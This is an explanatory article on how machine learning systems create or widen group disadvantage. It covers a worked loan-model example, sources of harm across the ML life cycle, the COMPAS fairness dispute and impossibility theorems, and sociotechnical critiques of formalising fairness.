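# How machine learning methods produce or amplify bias: formalisation, measurement and feedback loops

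## What bias means and how a machine learning system is built

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Banks use it to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Such a system is biased, in the sense that matters most here, when its outputs, or the way an institution uses them, systematically disadvantage a group of people.

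Some of that disadvantage arises because the examples come from an unequal world and the program reproduces what is in them. But the people who build a system also choose what to predict, which records to use and what to do with the result. Any of those choices can create a new disadvantage or widen one already in the records. Research on the subject grew quickly in the 2010s, but researchers did not settle on shared terms. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Most of the terms can be defined with one example, in which a lender wants a model to help it approve or refuse loans.

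### A lender's model, from the world to the data and back

Before the lender does anything, some groups of applicants already earn less than others, have smaller savings and hold less secure jobs, partly because earlier employers, landlords and banks discriminated against them. People without savings are more likely to miss a payment when their car breaks down. One group can therefore default (fail to repay) more often than another, even if the lender treats everyone the same.

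The next step is measurement, in which people turn that world into rows and columns. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) also uses a loan-approval system to show how many choices remain at this stage. The lender could collect data on everyone in its state, only on past applicants, or on people with credit cards. It must choose features, the facts about each person that the model will use, such as income, occupation and debt history. It must also choose a label, or target variable, which is the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict.

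The lender wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy. Creditworthiness is a construct, something nobody can observe directly, so the lender needs a proxy, an observable quantity to use in its place. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes one from a US Federal Reserve study of credit scores, based on data from 2003. The study counted a person as a bad risk if they fell 90 days or more behind on at least one account, or acquired a new collection-agency account or public record item. This definition puts a borrower who fell three months behind on one bill and then paid in full in the same category as one who never paid again.

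Learning is the stage that most people picture. An algorithm searches for a rule that links features to labels with as little error as possible on past records. In Suresh and Guttag's illustration, a team trains the model on six of every ten records, uses one to choose between versions, and keeps back three for a final test. The product is a score. Write X for the features and Y = 1 for default. The ideal score for a person with features x is then

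r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is the share of people with exactly those features who default. Deleting the column that records an applicant's group generally changes little when the dataset is large. Many other features correlate slightly with group membership, and together they let a model reconstruct it. A visit to a single website is a weak clue to a person's gender, for instance, while a whole browsing history is a strong one.

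To turn a score into a decision, the lender picks a cut-off based on how much it earns from good loans and loses on bad ones. *Classification* supposes, for illustration, that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. If p is the chance of default, the average return on a loan is (1 − p) − 6p times the profit from a good loan, which is positive only when p is below 1/7, or about 14%. A lender with those costs would turn away an applicant who has a five-in-six chance of repaying. A loan officer may follow the model's recommendation or override it.

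Then the decisions alter what the lender will measure next time. The lender can record whether approved applicants repay or default, but it has no such record for those it refused, a gap that researchers call selective labels. The next model therefore learns only from people the last one let through. Refusal may also change applicants' circumstances by denying them a chance to build a credit history, and a high interest rate can help cause the default that seemed to justify it. A cycle like this is called a feedback loop. The standard mathematics of classification leaves it out because, as *Classification* points out, it assumes that a prediction cannot influence the outcome.

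### Counting the lender's mistakes

In this invented example, 1,000 people apply for a loan, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The model flags everyone whose score is above the cut-off, and the lender refuses everyone flagged. Suppose we also know whether each applicant would have repaid, including those refused, which no real lender knows.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default | 48 | 64 | 112 |
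| Flagged, would repay | 72 | 96 | 168 |
| Approved, would default | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Approved, would repay | 468 | 224 | 692 |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome, here default, is true. It is 10% in group A (60 of 600) and 20% in group B (80 of 400). The true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the model flags, which is 80% in both groups (48 of 60 in A and 64 of 80 in B). The false positive rate is the share of people who would repay but whom the model flags anyway. It is 13% in A (72 of 540) and 30% in B (96 of 320), so a borrower who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused in group B as in group A.

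The share of flags that are correct is 40% in both groups (48 of 120 in group A and 64 of 160 in group B). A model whose flags are equally often correct in every group has predictive parity. This model has predictive parity but still wrongly flags reliable borrowers more often in B than in A, a conflict that proofs about fairness measures explain.

The meaning of "positive" varies between sources. In the table it means default, so a false positive is a person wrongly refused. Suresh and Guttag treat the deserving applicant as the positive case, so for them the same mistake is a false negative. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

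Overall accuracy leaves out most of the information in the table. The model is right about 804 of the 1,000 applicants, or 80%, but its accuracy is 86% in group A and 72% in group B. Accuracy is also a poor guide to what the lender wants. Approving everybody would be more accurate than using the model, because 860 applicants would repay. But if each default loses the lender six units and each repayment earns it one, approving everybody earns 20 units and using the model earns 524.

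The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the good decision, here a loan, and it does not depend on outcomes. It is 80% in group A (480 of 600) and 60% in group B (240 of 400), so B's rate is three quarters of A's. Under the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines, which date from 1978, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). Group B's rate would fall below that threshold if the decision were about hiring.

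The four-fifths rule has exceptions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact when it is statistically and practically significant, or when the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count when the numbers are small, or when special recruiting has made one group's applicants untypical. An employer can also justify adverse impact by validating the test, for example by showing that scores correlate with job performance. Lenders are subject to a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, but researchers use the four-fifths ratio as a benchmark outside hiring too. The guidelines may be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidance on unintended discrimination in hiring.

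### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, an estimate is biased when its average differs from the true value. If the lender's scores average 10% in group A and 20% in group B, they match the base rates, so neither group's average is statistically biased. A forecast of the lender's total losses that was always too low would be statistically biased, but it would not necessarily disadvantage any group.

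A second meaning of bias is a disparity between groups in some rate, such as the selection rate or the false positive rate. The table shows two large disparities. Disparities are easy to find, and many would concern no one, such as one between applicants with odd and even account numbers. According to *Classification*, discrimination concerns socially salient categories that have served in the past as a basis for unjustified and systematically adverse treatment.

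Wrongful discrimination, the third meaning, is a moral or legal judgement that nobody can make from the counts alone. The lender may say that its refusals reflect real differences in repayment. A critic may answer that past discrimination produced those differences, or that "90 days late on one account" is a bad measure of who deserves credit. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in an early work on bias in computer systems, included this judgement in their definition. They call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, which excludes systematic errors with no unfair result and unfair results that happen only once.

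From here on, the bare word "bias" means a systematic disadvantage to a group, whether or not anyone has shown it to be wrongful.

### Where a disadvantage can enter

Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by origin. As the encyclopedia OECS summarises their 1996 scheme, pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias from the context of use. The lender could encounter all three. Its old files may contain a prejudiced branch manager's refusals. Its form may have room for only one monthly income figure, which describes a seasonal worker badly. A model built for credit cards may be used for farm loans, where its patterns no longer hold.

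Suresh and Guttag offer a finer classification, with seven sources of harm that follow the life cycle of a machine learning system. They acknowledge that the categories overlap. The right-hand column of the table below applies each one to the lender.

| Source of harm | Stage | How it could arise at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | State of the world | Accurate records of an unequal economy still lead to more refusals in one group |
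| Representation bias | Measurement | Most past applicants live in cities, so the data hold few rural examples |
| Measurement bias | Measurement | Collectors watch one group's accounts more closely, so more of its late payments reach the files |
| Aggregation bias | Learning | A single rule covers everyone, although an irregular income means one thing for a farmer and another for a clerk |
| Learning bias | Learning | Training for the best overall accuracy costs accuracy in a small group |
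| Evaluation bias | Learning (testing) | The test records include too few members of one group to reveal the model's errors |
| Deployment bias | Decision | Loan officers use a score for default risk to set credit limits |

Some of their examples come from real systems. They illustrate representation bias with ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures on which researchers have trained many image-recognition models. It was meant to cover all natural images, but about 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in photographs from Pakistan or India. For aggregation bias, they cite a project on the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago. Experts from the community read the posts and found that phrases that might seem aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper.

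Feedback has no row of its own because Suresh and Guttag treat the whole process as cyclic. In their example, managers at a factory count workers' errors and inspect one site more often than the rest. They find more errors there because they inspect it more, so the site looks worse and they inspect it even more often.

The finer division is useful because the same disparity can need different repairs. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men because it had too few examples of women who had them. She adds more of these records and retrains the model, and it improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job applicants and gives women lower ratings. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because the model already had enough examples. Its labels were ratings given by people, and further ratings from the same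 source carried the same prejudice.

They also express the point in symbols. A sampling function s picks which people enter the data. The functions r and t turn what we want to know about those people into recorded features and labels, respectively. Training on the records produces the model f, and a last function h combines the model's prediction with everything else that affects the final decision. Collecting more data changes only s, so it helps the medical researcher, whose problem was in s, but not her colleague, whose problem was in t. Similarly, a better f does little about a loan officer who misuses the score, because the misuse happens in h.

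### Two readings of the same disparity

On the technical-defect reading, bias is a measurable property of a model or its data that engineers can find and reduce. OECS traces efforts to quantify algorithmic bias back at least to a "fairness index" of 1984. Someone who holds this view would expect to trace most disparities to a fault at a particular stage, such as a small sample or a badly chosen label. Repairing that fault should shrink the disparity, and the repair should still work once the system is in use. Tests before launch should also give a fair idea of the harm afterwards. The medical researcher's experience fits this reading.

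On the social-conditions reading, bias arises from the institutions and inequalities in which people build and use a system, so examining the model alone cannot show whether the system is biased. Green and Hu object that the field defines fairness through statistical metrics and treats historical data as accurate and neutral. They want the design and adoption of high-stakes systems to be "as much a matter of democratic deliberation as of technical analysis". If this reading is right, the same model should do different harm in different institutions, and a disparity removed at one stage should tend to return at another. Disputes over which measure of fairness is right should also persist even as models become more accurate, because the parties disagree about what they owe each other. In the lender's case, the remedy might be to change wages or the terms of the loan.

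### Why the kind of evidence matters

We cannot decide between these readings from a table of counts. Eight numbers, the counts of the four outcomes in each of two groups, determine every rate defined above. Two lenders could produce the same eight numbers even if one had a manager who disliked group B and the other applied even-handed rules to applicants who faced an unfair labour market. *Classification* argues that any fairness criterion that depends only on the joint statistics of features, group, score and outcome hides the mechanisms behind a disparity.

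To study the mechanisms, researchers need other methods, each of which reveals some causes and misses others. An ethnographer who observes a team can learn why it chose a label, but seldom how many people the choice harmed. An analyst who has a second, better record of the same people can check the label itself. A modeller can simulate a feedback loop for a hundred rounds, but the assumptions may not hold in any real city or bank. Experimenters can change one thing at a time, but usually in a setting simpler than the one of concern. Auditors observe systems in use on real people, but often cannot tell from outside which stage produced the gap. The following sections therefore present each kind of evidence separately. Proofs come first because they need no data beyond counts like those in the lender's table and hold for any numbers that meet their assumptions.

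## What can be proved about measures of fairness

The best-known dispute over fairness measures began in 2016 and concerned COMPAS, risk-scoring software that the US company Northpointe sells to courts to help them judge whether a defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software gives each a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

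The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, then looked up which defendants the police had arrested again within two years. The counts below come from its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats a medium or high score as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
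| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants because, among people with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe responded by citing the last row, which shows that a flag was correct about equally often for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way for any defendant. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, a page about the Northpointe product, "unequivocally rejects the ProPublica conclusion of racial bias".

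The two sides also argued about method. Some critics thought that a score of 5 was too low to count as a flag, but the gap in false positive rates remains at higher cut-offs. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended including people with less than two years of follow-up in one analysis. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later found an important error in ProPublica's files for studying reoffending within two years, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. These disputes don't explain how one set of records could support both sides.

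### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained it with one line of algebra. Take a group of n people, of whom a share p reoffend. The model flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the reoffenders, which makes TPR × p × n correct flags. Write PPV, for positive predictive value, for the share of all flags that are correct. Each correct flag then comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 0.6, for instance, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × n people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

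FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and the model's PPV and true positive rate are both 0.6 in each group. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the model flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of its flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the model flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of about 17%. This gap arises without anyone treating the groups differently. The same arithmetic applies to the lender's model in the earlier example, which had predictive parity but unequal false positive rates.

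Better prediction narrows the gap between the groups' false positive rates without changing their ratio. If PPV and the true positive rate both rise to 0.9 in each group, the false positive rates fall to 10% and about 4%. The difference shrinks from 23 percentage points to 6, but people who will not reoffend are still 2.3 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, because that ratio depends only on the base rates. Better prediction can therefore make the gap small, but cannot remove it while the other two measures are held equal across the groups.

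In the Broward data, the false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. By the same identity, this ratio is roughly the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate among black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher PPV. The difference in recorded rearrests therefore accounts for much of the disparity, though the score also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

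Chouldechova described three ways to trade off the measures. The first is to keep PPV equal and equalise the false positive rates, which leaves the false negative rates (the share of reoffenders whom the model misses) unequal. In Broward this would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%. The second is to keep PPV equal and equalise the false negative rates, which leaves the false positive rates unequal. The third is to give up equal PPV and set a different cut-off for each group, which Chouldechova thought preferable in at least some cases. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that when she tried this on the Broward data, the score was wrong equally often about both groups. The share of correct predictions stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants.

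She also worked out the effect of unequal error rates under a simple sentencing rule where flagged defendants get the longest permitted penalty and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties then equals the range of penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a range of ten months and the Broward rates, black defendants who do not reoffend would get penalties about two months longer on average than their white counterparts. Longer criminal records do not explain the whole disparity. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

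### The same conflict in scores

Some tools report a probability and leave the cut-off to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for these. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3, for example, 30% turn out to reoffend.
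- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that the known facts about each person determine the outcome with certainty.

The proof is short. Under calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of reoffenders in it, because 100 people with a score of 0.3 contribute 30 to the total and 30 of them reoffend. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. In a group with base rate p, the average score is then

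(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the two equations are x = 1 − y and x = (3/7)(1 − y). Both hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, so perfect prediction is not required. Giving everybody the base rate as their score would then meet all three conditions, but it would be of no use to a judge.

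This theorem rules out a small exception that the identity for flags allows. A model that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, whatever the base rates, and it could also catch the same share of reoffenders in each. But the people it leaves unflagged would then reoffend at different rates in the two groups, which violates calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a method can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

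The result does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a judge who estimates risks without a computer would not avoid the conflict. Kleinberg told ProPublica that the three had begun by hoping to repair COMPAS ("We thought, can we fix it?"). Four groups of scholars, working separately, found that nobody could satisfy both sides. The headline on that article went further than the proofs. With these base rates and imperfect prediction, requiring predictive parity makes unequal error rates inevitable, but whether those unequal rates amount to bias is a separate question.

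### Do unequal error rates show unfair treatment?

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that a difference in error rates between groups is usually not evidence of unfairness. It recommends that a decision-maker estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everybody. On this view, fairness depends on whether people near the threshold face the same standard. Error rates also count everyone far above and below it, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

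In an invented example, a judge has perfectly accurate estimates of the risk of reoffending for two groups of 1,000 people. Group A has 500 people with a 10% risk and 500 with a 50% risk. Group B has 800 people at 10% and 200 at 50%. The judge detains everybody whose risk is above 25%, so any two people with the same risk get the same decision. Even so, the judge detains 250 of the 700 people in A who would not reoffend, or 36%, compared with 100 of the 820 in B, or 12%.

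Now suppose the police start arresting people in group A for minor drug offences, and 300 more people with a 10% risk come before the judge, who releases them all. The false positive rate in A falls from 36% to 26%, although the new policy has helped nobody in the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar example to argue that a false positive rate is a poor guide to a group's welfare.

They also argue that forcing the rates to match can hurt both groups. The police rearrested 21% of black defendants in Broward for violent offences, compared with 12% of white defendants. Suppose society does best by detaining people whose risk of violent reoffending is above 25%. To equalise false positive rates with the least harm to society, a court would need thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The 2018 text swaps the two figures, but its argument requires this order.)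 White defendants with a risk of 20% would then go to jail even though detaining them does more harm than good. Black defendants with a risk of 30% would go free, and if they offended, the victims would mostly come from their own community.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues argued for equal error rates partly because these would push developers to gather better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that the information was already about as good for black defendants as for white defendants. When they predicted violent rearrest, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% among white defendants. They then discarded information about black defendants until the false positive rates were equal, which lowered the figure for black defendants from 76% to 57%, where chance would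 give 50%.

This objection applies to Northpointe as well as ProPublica, because PPV also depends on how risk is distributed. Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. A bank could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes. If applicants of both races defaulted equally often within each postcode, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still turn away creditworthy black applicants who lived in poorer areas.

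Defenders of error rates reply that the mistakes still harm someone. Nathan Srebro, a co-author of Hardt's, told ProPublica that under predictive parity one group is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. On this view, even if every decision was reasonable on the evidence, a person who was jailed but would not have reoffended has a complaint, and it matters if such people are concentrated in one group. The defence of a single threshold also assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detention might do more social harm in one group than in another, which could justify separate thresholds.

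Another reply concerns incentives. Penn and Patty (2026) point out in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that someone deciding whether to obey a rule compares the chance of a good outcome if they obey with the chance if they do not. Equal error rates make this comparison the same for both groups. Penn and Patty cite a 2020 result by Christopher Jung and colleagues, who showed that if evidence about behaviour is equally informative for both groups, the rule that minimises crime also equalises error rates.

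This reply supports ProPublica's case less than it might seem to. The incentive depends on the gap between the true and false positive rates, which in Broward was 27 percentage points for black defendants and 29 for white defendants. If people had been responding to the score, both groups would have had nearly the same incentive to stay out of trouble. The argument about who bears the mistakes is stronger here. Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that unequal false positive rates do not prove that a court applied a harsher standard to one group, but a court may still have reason to care how its mistakes are distributed between groups.

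### What a measure assumes about the world

Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument relies on accurate estimates of risk, but people disagree about what the records show. According to *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018), Sorelle Friedler and colleagues addressed this in 2016 by separating a "construct space" of the qualities that should determine a decision, such as intelligence, from an "observed space" of what the data record, such as test scores. Anyone who picks a fairness measure has to assume something about how the two spaces are related.

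One possible assumption is that the data describe people accurately. If so, two applicants with the same record are alike in what matters, and differences between groups in the records are real. A single threshold then makes sense, and equal selection rates would mean treating similar people differently.

The opposite assumption is that the groups are inherently alike, so any difference in the records comes from unequal opportunities or faulty measurement. Under this assumption, equal selection rates make sense, and a model that accurately reproduces the records also reproduces their distortion. The lender in the earlier example could defend its refusals using the first assumption, while its critic relied on the second.

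These positions cannot be combined. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the main result of Friedler's paper as a proof that no mechanism can be fair under both of the properties the paper defines. More data of the same kind would not settle which assumption is true, because the dispute is about what the data leave out. Chouldechova and Roth note that, in practice, a developer who corrects for supposed distortion sees the loss of measured accuracy at once, while the benefit depends on believing that the recorded world is not worth reproducing accurately.

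Corbett-Davies and Goel take a position between the two. They accept that past social and economic discrimination produced the differences in reoffending, which is close to the social-conditions reading. But they deny that this makes an estimate of somebody's present risk wrong, so they would leave the score as it is and have policymakers reduce the differences directly.

### When people respond to the rule

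The theorems treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty ask what happens if people change their behaviour in response to the rule, as taxpayers might when they learn how an agency picks returns to audit.

In their model each person either complies with a requirement or does not. Complying has a private cost, which is negative for people who would comply anyway. An algorithm sees an imperfect signal of what the person did and gives a favourable or unfavourable decision. The favourable one is worth an amount r more to the person, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. Let T be the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies and F the chance for someone who does not. A person complies if their cost is no more than

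r × (T − F).

The base rate of compliance is the share of people in the group whose costs are below that amount, so whoever sets the rule and the stakes also influences the base rate.

Penn and Patty prove that an institution can then achieve equal error rates and predictive parity together. It first adds some randomness to its decisions until T and F are the same in both groups. Then it adjusts the stakes for each group until both comply at the same rate. Because base rates and error rates are now equal, all the other measures match too. However, the same decision may bring a larger reward or a heavier fine for one group than for the other.

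Whether unequal stakes are necessary depends on how the costs of complying are distributed. Penn and Patty give three examples with normally distributed costs:

| Costs in group X (mean, standard deviation) | Costs in group Y | Comply without incentives (X, Y) | Stakes | Comply afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 50%, 16% | Zero for X, positive for Y | 50% in both |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 50%, 16% | Equal and positive | 84% in both |
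| 0, 2 | −1, 1 | 50%, 84% | Equal and negative | 16% in both |

In the first example, complying is harder for Y across the whole range of costs. Equal stakes would always leave fewer people complying in Y than in X, so only unequal stakes can close the gap. When T − F is 0.5, the gap closes if a favourable decision is worth 2 units to members of Y and nothing to members of X. The institution could also reward X, but it would then have to reward Y even more.

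In the second example, the costs in X are more spread out, and a strong enough incentive brings both groups to the same rate with equal stakes. The third example also has equal stakes, but only because the institution punishes compliance until hardly anyone in either group complies. Penn and Patty rule this out by also requiring that a classifier not discourage the behaviour it is supposed to encourage.

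The result applies to a narrow range of cases. Penn and Patty present their procedure as a proof of what is possible and do not recommend it. The version in their proof gives a favourable decision to half of the people who do not comply. The model suits tax compliance or eligibility for benefits, where people can anticipate the rule. Penn and Patty exclude matters already fixed, such as a criminal history or a medical diagnosis, so the model offers little help with defendants whose scores depend on past arrests. But it shows that an institution can partly determine the base rate it measures. On the social-conditions reading, one would look for a remedy in that influence, because an institution that changes what people gain from complying can remove a conflict that adjusting the model alone cannot.

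### What the proofs leave open

If two groups reoffend at different rates, no risk score can be calibrated for both groups and also give them the same average score among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders, unless it predicts perfectly. Because this is a mathematical proof, it applies to future systems as well as present ones, whatever their data or algorithm. A court or legislature can therefore know, without testing the product, that a developer who promises all of these properties is promising something impossible.

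Which aim to give up is a separate question, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation. Legislators in Idaho tried to choose with a 2019 bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it never passed. Critics of such rules want to judge a policy by its results instead. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a much-revised version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) sort the formal definitions into those that limit the effect of decisions on disparities and those that limit the effect of characteristics such as race on decisions. They prove that rules of both kinds can backfire. In their college admissions example, following several popular definitions would produce a class that is both less diverse and less prepared than the college could otherwise have admitted. A college that values diversity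 and preparation therefore has good reason to avoid those rules, but it still has to decide how much of one to exchange for the other. Many social scientists doubt that any formula can capture what fairness requires.

The equations above also hold for the recorded data whether or not the labels are accurate. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the records show arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants with no new arrest had probably committed another offence. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates could differ even where the true ones do not. Some of the people counted as wrongly flagged would in fact have reoffended without getting caught.

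## What social scientists say is lost in formalisation

Many sociologists, lawyers and philosophers argue that stating a social aim in mathematical terms leaves out part of it, so a system could pass every test on accurate records and still be unjust. This objection is more general than the problem that arrest records measure crime poorly, which better records might fix.

Some engineers agree that the conversion can cause bias. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, describe how Netflix replaced ratings of one to five stars with a choice between liking a film and not liking it. The new form may be easier to fill in, but it records a viewer's favourite film and a merely pleasant one in the same way, which affects what Netflix recommends. Dobbe and colleagues argue that such choices need a justification, which often includes a value judgement.

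*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness belongs to whole social and legal systems, such as courts and labour markets, so calling a piece of software fair is a category error. Computer scientists learn to describe a component by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it, a habit called abstraction. The paper lists five "traps", each a way of leaving out something on which fairness depends. Two of the five co-authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write formal measures of fairness, and the paper calls for reforming the field rather than abandoning it.

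### Judges who follow only some of the scores

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that ought to be fair. In the narrowest frame, a developer checks only how accurately a model predicts its labels. Fairness research widens the frame to include the data, which lets a developer compare groups. Selbst and colleagues want the frame to also include the people and institutions that use the model.

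Their example is pretrial risk scores, as used in Broward County. A vendor might guarantee that certain cut-offs will keep the racial gap in treatment below some percentage. But a judge, not the software, sees the score and then decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention.

In a hypothetical case, a tool recommends detention for 300 of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. Judges release 100 of those 300 in group A but only 20 in group B, and follow every other recommendation. They detain 20% of group A and 28% of group B. The tool recommends detention at the same rate for both groups, so testing the tool alone would not reveal the difference of eight percentage points in the court's decisions.

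A Kentucky study quoted in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) fits this account. It found that risk assessment benefited white defendants more than black defendants. The study attributed this to judges in mostly white rural counties relaxing their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, rather than to a racially biased score. An audit of the score alone would have missed this. But the researchers measured how judges responded, so quantitative work can capture what such an audit omits.

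### Other courts, changed courts and no tool at all

Programmers value reusable code, and the same code can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work. The portability trap is to assume that code that is fair in one setting will be fair in another. A definition of fairness that suits hiring may be wrong for bail, and even two courts may have different local concerns. Selbst and colleagues compare this with French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, a case that the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how anyone would meter the electricity and pay for it.

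A new tool can also change how the people around it behave, which is the ripple effect trap. Judges might defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. Defendants might lie when answering COMPAS questions, such as how many of their friends have been arrested. The purpose of sentencing may also shift. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A dangerousness score is mainly relevant to one, keeping dangerous people locked up, and that aim may gain weight simply because it comes with a number.

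The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. A team that starts with a tool and gradually adds social context never asks whether to build the tool. For pretrial detention, Selbst and colleagues would first compare the tool with existing human procedures and with policies that might make it unnecessary, such as a presumption that people charged with non-violent crimes go free.

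Much of the evidence for these three traps comes from older technologies. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, for example, radiologists and technicians used the machines in their existing power struggle. Such cases show that ripple effects happen, but not how common or how large they are with risk scores.

### Procedural, contextual and contestable

The remaining trap, formalism, concerns the meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues argue that no formula captures it, because fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable.

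Calling fairness "procedural" means that it depends on how somebody reached a decision. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks US law, but may legally fire the same worker for other reasons. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a formula that compares only outcomes cannot distinguish them. The four-fifths rule covers only the first step of a legal argument. After an employer has justified a test, a worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

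"Contextual" means that whether a distinction is wrong depends on the society and the setting. Schools and employers routinely distinguish between people, and the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that only cultural context can determine when this is wrong. The setting also affects which mistakes matter most. If a program that screens CVs wrongly passes a candidate, the employer does a little extra work, but if it wrongly rejects one, that person loses the chance at the job. In a court, wrongly flagging a defendant may put them in jail. A measure designed for use anywhere leaves out the facts that make these cases different.

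"Contestable" means that people may legitimately keep disagreeing about fairness and change the rules through legislation, lawsuits and campaigns. A formula can express one side's position but cannot end the dispute. A team that writes one definition into code takes a side, often without any public process. Selbst and colleagues also fear "rhetorical closure", in which developers treat the problem as solved because the software contains a fairness measure.

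These arguments show that no formula captures all of fairness, but they do not show that formulas are useless, and Selbst and colleagues do not claim that. A judge who accepts all three points may still want to know the false positive rate in each group. Selbst and colleagues suggest providing the procedural part of fairness alongside the software, by pairing a model that people can interpret with a formal chance for defence lawyers to challenge its results.

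### Institutions already simplify

Courts, schools and benefit offices reduced people to categories long before machine learning. A tax form omits most of a person's life, but few people think tax offices should stop using forms. Critics of formalisation therefore need to say what a model loses that a form or a rulebook did not. Selbst and colleagues partly accept this argument, since a model of everyone and everything connected with a tool would lose the benefits of abstraction. They recommend including at least one social element, such as an institution or a person's likely response.

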